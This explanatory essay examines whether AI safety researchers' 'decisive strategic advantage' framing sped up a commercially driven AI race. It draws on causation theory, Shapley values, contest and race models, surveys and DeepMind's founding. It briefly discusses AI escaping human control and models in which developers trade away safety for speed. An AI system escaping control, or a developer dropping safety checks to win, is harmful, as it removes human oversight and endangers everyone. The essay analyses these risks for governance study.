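# Does safety researchers' framing matter to an AI race already driven by commerce?

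## Do researchers' words speed up the AI race? The charge and the reply

The "AI race" is the contest to build ever more capable artificial intelligence. The main contestants are a few American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with Chinese firms and, in many accounts, the two countries' governments. For more than a decade, some researchers have warned that AI could exceed human abilities and escape human control. Critics charge that these researchers helped start the race, or made it faster and more reckless, by describing AI as a prize that would go only to whoever reached it first. The usual reply is that companies, investors and states would have raced anyway.

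The dispute is about framing, which is how a speaker describes a subject, including which features and stakes come first, rather than which facts the speaker reports. Two people can agree about everything a new AI model does, yet one may present it as a product and the other as a weapon. Many of the people being criticized are governance researchers, who study how to regulate and manage AI, in this case mainly to prevent catastrophes. They have reason to choose their words differently if the critics are right. The reply is that milder language would mean giving up a warning without slowing anyone down.

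### The intelligence explosion and the prize for coming first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the research that improves AI, the improved systems would do that research better, and capability would rise rapidly from AGI to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several feedback loops of this kind. Better AI can improve AI software, chip design and chip manufacturing capacity, and each advance attracts more investment. They think the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on may already be an early stage of the process.

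Such a loop could turn a small lead into an enormous one. When progress is steady, a company six months behind sells a slightly worse product. If the leader's systems start to improve themselves within days, a six-month lead could amount to what would normally be decades of technological progress. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that gives its holder advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a passage Mateusz quotes in a 2025 analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis.

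Whether anyone could gain such a lead is uncertain. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that technologies normally show diminishing returns, and that hardware, factories and electricity would limit even a system that improved itself. Rivals would also catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. Mateusz adds that a far superior power often fails to gain control, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The critics' argument, though, depends less on whether such a lead is possible than on whether people with large budgets believe it is.

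### The charge

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early academic statement of the worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they wrote in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They distinguished the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race, which include corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to frame the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. They were concerned with race rhetoric in general, and discussed the research community as a group that could respond to the danger. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead.

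The charge against safety researchers is narrower, and it needs three things to be true:

1. Researchers describe powerful AI as a prize that whoever arrives first will keep.
2. The leaders of companies and governments come to believe this because of what the researchers wrote or said.
3. Those leaders then race, meaning that they accept extra cost or danger in order to be first, and they would not have done so to the same degree otherwise.

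Few people dispute the opening step, since the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" came from Bostrom's book. It is also hard for researchers to avoid, because anyone who warns against rushing to superintelligence has to explain why someone would want to get there first. That means describing the prize along with the danger, and a reader can take away only the prize.

There is some evidence that safety researchers' beliefs about AI spread to officials and companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) reports that the ideas of "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT appeared. These are the researchers' own terms, which suggests that officials got them from researchers. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) distinguishes investors and contractors who probably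 talk about China for profit from the heads of the leading labs. She finds a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game in the early writings of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

But winner-take-all talk also came from people who didn't need safety researchers to prompt it. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 declaration that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Some speakers may not have believed what they said. Transformer reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. A lobbyist can use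 that argument without having any view on superintelligence. In such cases, researchers supplied at most some of the vocabulary.

It is easiest to see how belief leads to action between states. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma in which one country invests to protect itself, and its rival reads the investment as a threat and responds. Each response then looks like proof that the race was real all along, so a false belief can become true. This matters because China may not have been racing to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. They concluded that US companies were racing among themselves and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Rendall and colleagues still saw no Chinese drive toward superintelligence in autumn 2026, and warned that the United States could provoke one.

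Political scientists call one part of this process securitization, in which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Werner stresses that this depends on an audience, because presenting something as a threat to survival has no effect unless the people with power accept the description. A researcher's essay therefore cannot securitize AI by itself, and the critics need evidence about its readers as well as its text.

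### The reply

In its strongest form the reply consists of three separate claims, and each would need its own evidence.

The first is that companies would compete for markets anyway. AI that can write software, answer customers or search documents is worth money whether or not it improves itself, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Competition can also explain carelessness. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long-standing literature on how competition and externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) together increase risk-taking. Safety researchers have often said much the same. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the race to nations and corporations that feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to secure their positions and survive. Even Arbel and Tokson, who want to abandon the race metaphor, expect that without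 it, normal competitive pressure would continue and development would not stall.

The claim about investors is that they would pay for AI anyway. Mateusz says the hope of great profits from automating valuable mental work is a major reason the industry has grown over the past decade. An investor who expects AI to do a share of the world's paid office work has enough reason to fund it, even without believing that one company will dominate the others. This claim is easier to challenge than the one about markets, because the leading companies openly say they are spending on AGI, a goal that safety researchers also helped to publicize. Defending it would require showing that investors would have put the same sums into AI if it had been described as ordinary software.

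Finally, states would seek the lead in any general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is useful across the economy and improves many other activities. Most scholars put AI in this class. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is not a specific weapon. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the country's AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through industry, does not mention AGI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that national power depends more on how widely a country adopts such a technology than on who invents it.

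The best evidence for this last claim may come from Washington. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleague David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. So officials in the same administration rejected a central part of the researchers' account and still wanted to win. If all three claims hold, the race is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

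### Racing and ordinary competition

The main rejoinder is that the reply explains why there is competition but not why anyone should think first place decides everything. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates grew rich from electricity, cars and computers, yet every developed country now has all three and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Stealth bombers are a better comparison for most AI, since a country without the best ones still has aircraft that are only somewhat worse.

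On this view, only a fast intelligence explosion would make AI a race in the full sense, and Alexander doubts that one will happen. He suspects that many people picked up race talk from those who do expect an explosion, without noticing that it depends on that expectation. They then inconsistently treat AI as just another technology when someone raises the danger, but as a contest for the future when someone proposes delay.

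Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of the field, distinguishes what people are doing from what their incentives favor. On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, she imagines champions playing chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. Companies may likewise be hurrying even though hurrying is not their best selfish strategy. Writing in TIME in 2023, Grace said that whether it is depends on factors including how much a slower pace improves safety, how rivals respond, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

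A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the value of second place matters. Suppose skipping six months of safety testing raises a company's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, but brings a probability *p* of an accident that leaves it with nothing. First place is worth 100.

In ordinary competition for customers and profit, coming second is still profitable and might be worth 80. The careful company then expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. The hasty one expects (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80), or (1 − *p*) × 94, where *p* is the risk of an accident, so haste is the better choice only if that risk is below about 4 percent. If second place is worth nothing, the careful company expects 50 and the hasty one (1 − *p*) × 70, so haste is better at any risk up to about 29 percent. The two cases differ only in the company's estimate of what second place is worth, which a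 persuasive essay could change.

The same numbers illustrate Grace's doubt. If rushing carried more than a 29 percent chance of losing control of the AI, it would be a mistake even in a winner-take-all contest. The numbers also partly support the reply, because the company in ordinary competition still accepts some danger, and its calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

The rejoinder also has a weak point, because leaders could believe that coming first is decisive without any theory of an intelligence explosion. Executives might expect one supplier to dominate the AI market. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since companies keep overtaking one another and customers switch easily, but they grant that both sides have strong arguments. In a July 2026 analysis, the Austrian institute oiip described AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, citing frontier models,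 computing power and talent. So evidence that a leader thought second place was worthless does not show that the leader got the idea from safety researchers.

### Five things the word "race" covers

The AI race has at least five parts, and researchers' framing could affect one of them without affecting the others. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the race as a single event that researchers either caused or did not.

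- Who takes part. Researchers' ideas might have led particular people to found a company, even if large technology firms would have built AI regardless.
- When it starts. A contest that was bound to come can still come years earlier or later.
- How fast it goes, in money, computing power and the time between new models.
- How much danger the participants accept. This is where the value of second place matters most. US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people it serves.
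- How far governments treat AI as a security matter, for instance by restricting exports or by exempting developers from ordinary regulation. Commerce gives a weaker explanation here than it does for speed, because many companies would rather sell to a rival country than lose it as a market. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has called US export controls "misguided", as Transformer notes.

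## How to estimate the effect of one cause among several

Nobody can rerun the past decade with the same companies but without safety researchers speaking up. Any estimate of what the researchers' framing added to the AI race therefore has to rely on a comparison, such as with an imagined history, a mathematical model, a similar case, or a group of people who read a different framing. The effect may also differ among the five outcomes, which range from who takes part to how far governments treat AI as a security matter.

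### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume stated a version of this in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought people should imagine an event's absence by keeping history as it was until just before the event, changing as little as possible to remove it, and letting the world run on from there.

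Applying the test to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* means removing only the book from the world of 2014 and keeping the technology companies, chips and earlier writing on dangerous AI. A world in which nobody had ever worried about AI would be a much bigger change. We also need to specify what would have replaced the book. Critics of framing usually compare a dramatic warning with a milder version of the same warning, while many defenders compare it with silence, so the two sides can reach different answers even if they agree on the facts.

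A cause need not make its effect certain. Lewis's later version of the test allows for chance by counting an event as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Suppose an essay raised someone's chance of founding an AI company from 10 to 40 percent, and that person did found one. Under this test, the essay was a cause, even though the company might have existed without it.

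The simple test has trouble with overdetermined events, which have more than one sufficient cause. If two assassins shoot a dictator at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, removing one shot would not have saved him, so the test implies that neither shot killed him. Lewis thought people had no clear judgment about such cases and that the cases were poor tests of a theory.

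Pre-emption is different because one cause acts first and forestalls another. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first fire. The dictator would have died anyway, but the first assassin plainly killed him. Lewis reached that verdict by following the chain of events. The bullet would not have been in the air without the shot, and once it was in the air the second assassin had given up, so the death depended on the bullet. In a harder case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy never gives up, so at every stage the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's rock.

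The AI race could fit either pre-emption or overdetermination. For example, a founder who fears unsafe AI might start a laboratory, and a large company that was planning a similar one might fund the founder's instead. The company's plan would show that some laboratory would have existed without the founder, but not that commerce created this one. To tell pre-emption from overdetermination, a researcher would have to find out what the company did with its own plan and why.

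In 2000 Lewis proposed that causes affect whether, when and how something happens. This fits the dispute better than a yes-or-no test, because a race that would have happened anyway could still have started at a different time or taken a different form. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a forest that would have burned in January but, because it rained in December, burned in February. Most people would say that the rain delayed the fire but didn't cause it. Similarly, researchers might have brought the AI race forward by two years without causing it. Those two years could matter a great deal to a government that is still writing its safety rules. Researchers might also have changed the race's form by influencing which people lead the companies or what those people say they are building.

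Another of the encyclopedia's examples suggests where to look for evidence. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. An observer can't tell whom they are obeying until the two orders differ. Commerce and the belief in a decisive prize are often both reasons to build faster. Decisions are informative when the two favor different choices, such as when a company turns down a profitable product to put its computing power into a distant research goal.

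Blame is a separate matter from the size of an effect. If a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers and the flowers die, either could have saved them, but people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. Critics may likewise single out researchers because they expected more care from them than from companies, which they expect to chase profit. That complaint could be fair even if the researchers' effect was small.

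### Two numbers for one contribution

Suppose someone could measure the intensity of racing on a scale from 0 to 100. The following numbers are purely an illustration.

| Causes present | Racing intensity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Commerce alone | 90 |
| Framing alone | 40 |
| Both | 100 |

Framing's marginal contribution is what it adds when commerce is already present, which is 100 − 90 = 10. Its Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. Framing adds 40 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25. Commerce adds 90 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 75.

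The marginal contribution of 10 is how much racing would fall if researchers changed their words and the companies stayed as they are. A researcher deciding how to phrase a paper needs that number. The Shapley value of 25 is framing's share when the whole result is divided between its causes without treating either as mere background, which suits a historian assigning credit or blame. Shapley values always add up to the total, here 100, while the marginal contributions of 10 and 60 add up to only 70 because either cause alone could have produced the remaining 30.

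Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for the second approach with cases where marginal contributions look absurd. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the marginal contribution of each was zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and together do 10 million units of harm. Any one release would have done all the damage, so each person's marginal contribution is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each a million units of harm.

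If fifty essays by safety researchers describe superintelligence as a decisive prize, removing one may have no effect on the race, though removing all fifty might. An author estimating the effect of a single essay and a professional association considering a norm for the whole field could therefore get different answers and both be correct.

Sempere also recommends Shapley values for making decisions. In one example, twenty people can either join a shared project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each carry out a separate project worth 10. If they all maximize their own counterfactual impact, they choose the shared project and produce 100 units of value instead of 200. This is a good argument for using Shapley values when many people share a goal and can adopt a common rule. It doesn't apply to companies that want to sell AI and researchers who want to prevent a disaster. If the researchers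 in the illustration changed their language, racing would fall by 10, whatever share of the blame they deserved.

The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the causes. Sempere shows that splitting a government into ten agencies changes the credit due to a charity that works with it. Suppose commerce in the table is really two causes, customers and investors. Framing's Shapley value falls from 25 to 20 if either of them alone is enough to produce the 90, and rises to 30 if both are necessary. Framing's marginal contribution is 10 in all three cases.

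The Shapley value can also be smaller than the marginal contribution. Suppose framing has no effect without commerce, commerce alone produces 60, and the two together produce 100. Framing's marginal contribution is then 40, but its Shapley value is only 20. The most important question is whether framing substitutes for the commercial motive or amplifies it, and we can't answer that with arithmetic.

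### What a bigger prize does to effort

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is a standard economic model of rivals who spend money to win a prize. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a company that makes a tenth of the effort has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

Let there be *n* equal rivals, a prize worth *V* and a cost *c* for each unit of effort. If total effort is *X*, one more unit from a single company raises its chance of winning by (*n* − 1)/(*nX*). The company keeps adding effort until the expected gain from another unit, *V*(*n* − 1)/(*nX*), equals the cost *c*. Rearranging gives the total:

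*X* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*nc*)

| Situation | Rivals | Prize | Unit cost | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 4 | 100 | 1 | 75 |
| A 5% belief in an extra prize of 1,000 | 4 | 150 | 1 | 112.5 |
| The same belief, with effort seeming twice as costly | 4 | 150 | 2 | 56.25 |
| Two rivals | 2 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Three rivals | 3 | 100 | 1 | about 67 |

The second row illustrates the critics' case. The companies already have a commercial reason to compete, and they see only a one-in-twenty chance that there is a decisive prize. Because that prize is so large, even this small chance adds 50 to the expected value of winning, and effort rises by half. An executive could therefore think the intelligence explosion very unlikely and still spend much more because it is possible.

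In the third row, the same framing also persuades the companies that the technology is dangerous. If the danger makes each unit of effort seem twice as costly, total effort falls to a quarter below its starting level. A 50 percent increase in perceived cost would leave total effort unchanged. The net effect of a warning therefore depends on how much the reader believes each half of it, and the model gives no reason to assume that framing speeds up a race.

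But this assumes that a company expects more harm to itself the harder it races. That is reasonable for lawsuits or a damaged reputation, but less obvious for a catastrophe that would hit everyone, whichever company caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that situation and finds that a large enough advantage for the winner makes players race as if the risk were absent, however terrible the disaster. A company that holds back loses the prize and remains exposed to its rivals' mistakes. If the model is right, warnings about the most serious dangers might do the least to slow the race.

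In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result for two companies that can watch each other. In their model, technological progress raises a company's profits but also the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' earnings. If another month of progress would raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk of ruin, a company continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the company wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If each immediately sees what the other does and both know the other is rational, they stop no later than that point.

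The result changes when companies distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where each company suspects that its rival will never stop, and where news of a stop arrives late. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust they almost always stop. This suggests that framing can matter without changing anyone's estimate of the prize, because describing a rival as never stopping lowers the trust on which stopping depends. Talk about China could have this effect even if nobody in the conversation believed in an intelligence explosion.

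In the contest formula, total effort also depends on the number of rivals. A third rival raises it from 50 to about 67, and a fourth adds about 8. If researchers inspired the founding of a new laboratory, their influence would therefore have mattered most when there were few other laboratories.

These results depend on the form of the contest. In *Search Contests* (2026), rivals pay for repeated random draws and the best draw wins. With no limit on draws, their total spending equals the prize however many rivals there are, so a new entrant adds nothing to it, although a bigger prize still adds a great deal. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the Tullock result for cases where effort becomes steadily more expensive. If cost rises with the square of effort, a 50 percent larger prize still raises spending by 50 percent, but raises effort by only about 22 percent. Investment figures could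 then exaggerate how much faster the technology is advancing.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Safety researchers produced the best-known model of an AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. The paper studies how much safety a team would sacrifice to be first.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

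In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

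The probability of disaster depends heavily on the value of second place. With two teams and μ = 1, it is 50 percent if coming second is worth nothing (*e* = 1). If coming second is worth 80 percent of winning (*e* = 0.2), the teams take full precautions and the probability is zero. With five teams and *e* = 1, it is 80 percent.

The contest model and *Racing to the Precipice* measure different things. In the contest model, companies choose how hard to work, so a bigger prize makes the race faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability is a matter of luck, so teams can speed up only by skimping on safety. Researchers' framing could increase the danger in the second model, through greater enmity or more teams, without increasing investment. It could also double spending in the first model while leaving the companies' attitude to safety unchanged.

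Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could be harmful. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent when the teams learn everyone's capability, because a leader with a close rival has reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's companies, by contrast, usually benefit from seeing each other clearly, because a company that knows its rival has stopped can stop too. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *ai race*, public leaders and intellectuals who frame AI as winner-take-all may themselves create a hazard.

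Real people's behaviour fits these models only loosely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

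Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would behave more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. In a later analysis of 338 participants, unsafe play was more common after the opponent had played unsafely, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The second pattern fits the worry about telling companies that they are losing. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and every participant read the same description of the race, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the effect of wording.

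### Evidence from actual decisions

Researchers can use models to show how framing could affect the race. They can estimate its actual effect by examining particular decisions, comparing similar cases or looking at market prices.

Process tracing means testing a causal claim against documents and testimony about how a decision was made. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test. The weakest is a "straw in the wind" test, which makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. A claim must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. Passing a "smoking gun" test comes close to proving a claim, while failing one weakens it only slightly. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but such tests are rare in social science.

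Suppose the claim is that an executive approved a new AI project because of researchers' writing about superintelligence. The claim passes a hoop test only if the executive encountered the idea before approving the project. A private memo from the time in which the executive gave the idea as the reason and admitted that the project made no commercial sense would be a smoking gun. A speech about superintelligence two years later would be a straw in the wind.

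Political scientists have begun to express such tests as probabilities. For example, an investigator might start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that framing made the difference.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if framing mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive knew the argument beforehand | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
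| A private memo gives the argument as the main reason | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Knowing that an executive had read Bostrom should change the estimate of the framing's effect only slightly, because many people in the industry had read him, whatever their motives. Much of the public argument rests on this kind of evidence.

The main weakness of process tracing is that documents and witnesses can mislead. Founders have reason to describe a commercial decision as a mission, particularly when they are recruiting idealistic researchers. Once AI becomes controversial, they may have reason to deny that fear played any part. Even someone writing a sincere memo might record only the reason they found easiest to defend. Andrew Bennett noted in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that a smoking gun supports one explanation without excluding others. Rival explanations can sometimes both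 be true, as Collier noted in a 2019 addendum, so an executive may want the profit and also believe in the prize.

Another approach is to compare cases that are alike except for the suspected cause. One might look for two companies of similar size, with similar customers and access to chips, whose leaders had very different exposure to safety researchers' ideas. If both raced equally hard, framing would look less important. One could compare countries in a similar way.

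Comparing companies is difficult because there are few cases, and they differ in many ways at once. American and Chinese companies work under different governments, have different access to chips and raise money differently. They also watch each other, so a Chinese company might race because an American one did, even if its own leaders had never heard of an intelligence explosion. Collier recommends supplementing any comparison of a few cases with evidence from within each one. For the AI race, that means using process tracing to check whether the difference that stands out in the comparison played a part in the companies' decisions.

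Event studies measure how market prices move when news arrives. Suppose an AI company's shares fall 6 percent on the day of a prominent warning, while the whole market falls 2 percent. If the shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, the market's decline accounts for 3 points of the fall, and the warning might account for the other 3. But if the shares typically differ from their expected level by 2 points a day, a gap that large would occur by chance on roughly one trading day in seven.

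*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) applies the method to bond yields around the release of major AI models. It compares these yield changes with those around placebo dates, which are days with no such release. If yields moved as much around the placebo dates, the releases probably did not matter. A similar check would help with the share price moves of September 2026.

Event studies work badly when several pieces of news arrive together, or when investors knew about an event in advance. An idea that spreads through books, conferences and private conversations over ten years has no clear date. A share price also reflects expected profits, so it might fall after a warning because investors expect regulation, even if the company's engineers keep working at the same speed.

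### Survey experiments on race wording

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people to read different wordings. If the groups are large enough, the wording is the only systematic difference between them. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on the US–China race as part of a survey of American opinion. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the full survey sampled 2,000 people, recruited through the polling company YouGov.

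GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries investing billions of dollars in military and surveillance systems. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
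- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

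Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it lowered agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article had little effect, which counts against the idea that a call to stay ahead easily persuades the public to race. But the Hawking article also had little effect, and it carried the same warning about war as the Musk article. The difference might come from the speaker, the extra appeal to humanity, or chance.

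This experiment has a larger problem as a test of the critics' charge. The control group also read about an arms race, so the experiment compared arguments about the race and did not measure the effect of hearing the word "race" itself. The articles were also about war with China, and none presented superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first.

Gallup found in 2025 that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and that 53 percent did when asked to consider other nations building them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5. The 14-point difference is large, but nothing in the published results suggests that Gallup assigned the two questions at random. The second question also changed the supposed facts, not just the wording, and someone who opposes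 starting an arms race can consistently want to respond to one.

In other polls, answers depend heavily on what the question makes people give up. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 Americans, 37 percent gave US leadership in AI the highest possible score for importance. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important. But when the polling firm Change Research made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead, according to its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Although none of these polls randomized race wording, together they suggest that many Americans want the US to lead in AI but not to race in the stricter sense of accepting extra danger.

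Some recent experiments use random assignment but fit the question poorly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which people chose between sets of AI rules with different features. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to give authority over AI to government rather than to companies. The experiment varied the rules but not the description of the race. A small test on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, is closer to the question. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation, about half of them after imagining themselves as a president facing a sudden Chinese breakthrough. The crisis story may have raised their estimates,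 but with about twenty people in each group, only a very large effect would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

### From the public to executives and officials

The critics' claim is about a few hundred unusually powerful people, and a survey of the public is a poor guide to how they would react to an argument. Most respondents have thought little about AI, and their answers have no consequences for them. The head of an AI company has heard the arguments many times and is under pressure from investors, employees and competitors, so one more article might not change that person's views. But someone who has spent years among people who expect superintelligence has had far more exposure to the idea than any experiment can provide.

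An essay's average effect on readers can also misrepresent its effect on the race. If an essay leaves 999 readers unmoved and persuades the thousandth to start an AI lab, a survey experiment would show no effect, though the essay may have changed who takes part in the race. An essay could move public opinion by ten points and still change nothing at a company whose board ignores polls.

A poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) offers some evidence of a gap between leaders' approach to the AI race and voters' feelings about it. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants limits on AI, paid for the poll. The RAND survey found that Americans who knew more about AI cared more about US leadership but were no more worried about China leading. If that pattern extends to people who work on AI, they may respond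 more to the promise of the technology and less to talk of a foreign rival.

In the closest experiment on officials, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and control emails only described the organization. The researchers also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The stories included growing competition between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software, according to the researchers' summary for The Living Library.

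Stories increased engagement by 34 percent over the control emails and expert information by 28 percent, but the competition frame attracted no more interest than the ethical one. If race language had a special hold on officials, the competition frame should have done better. However, Schiff and Schiff measured clicks on links and attendance at a webinar, which are weak evidence of how an official would vote. Getting an official's attention can even backfire. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories meant to build state legislators' support for childcare policies sometimes weakened it. State legislators also don't control export policy or decide how quickly a company trains its next model. Evidence about the people who do has to come mainly from what they wrote and did at the time.

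## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety researchers' framing probably had its best chance of changing the AI race by influencing who joined it, because an idea alone may determine whether someone starts a company. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took AGI seriously before their companies had anything to sell, and all three groups had ties to people who worried about AGI.

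### DeepMind's introduction to Peter Thiel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He first hoped to hasten the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI would transform the world. He later turned the institute toward "friendly AI", AI whose goals are safe for people, and became one of the best-known people predicting disaster from AI. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Keach Hagey traces much of today's AI industry to Yudkowsky's connection with Thiel, an investor who supported his work. WIRED published the piece as an excerpt from Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*.

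According to Hagey, Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. Shane Legg was the co-founder closest to Yudkowsky's circle. TIME reports that Legg began a PhD in 2003 because he took his own prediction about AI seriously, and that he titled his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, intending to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems.

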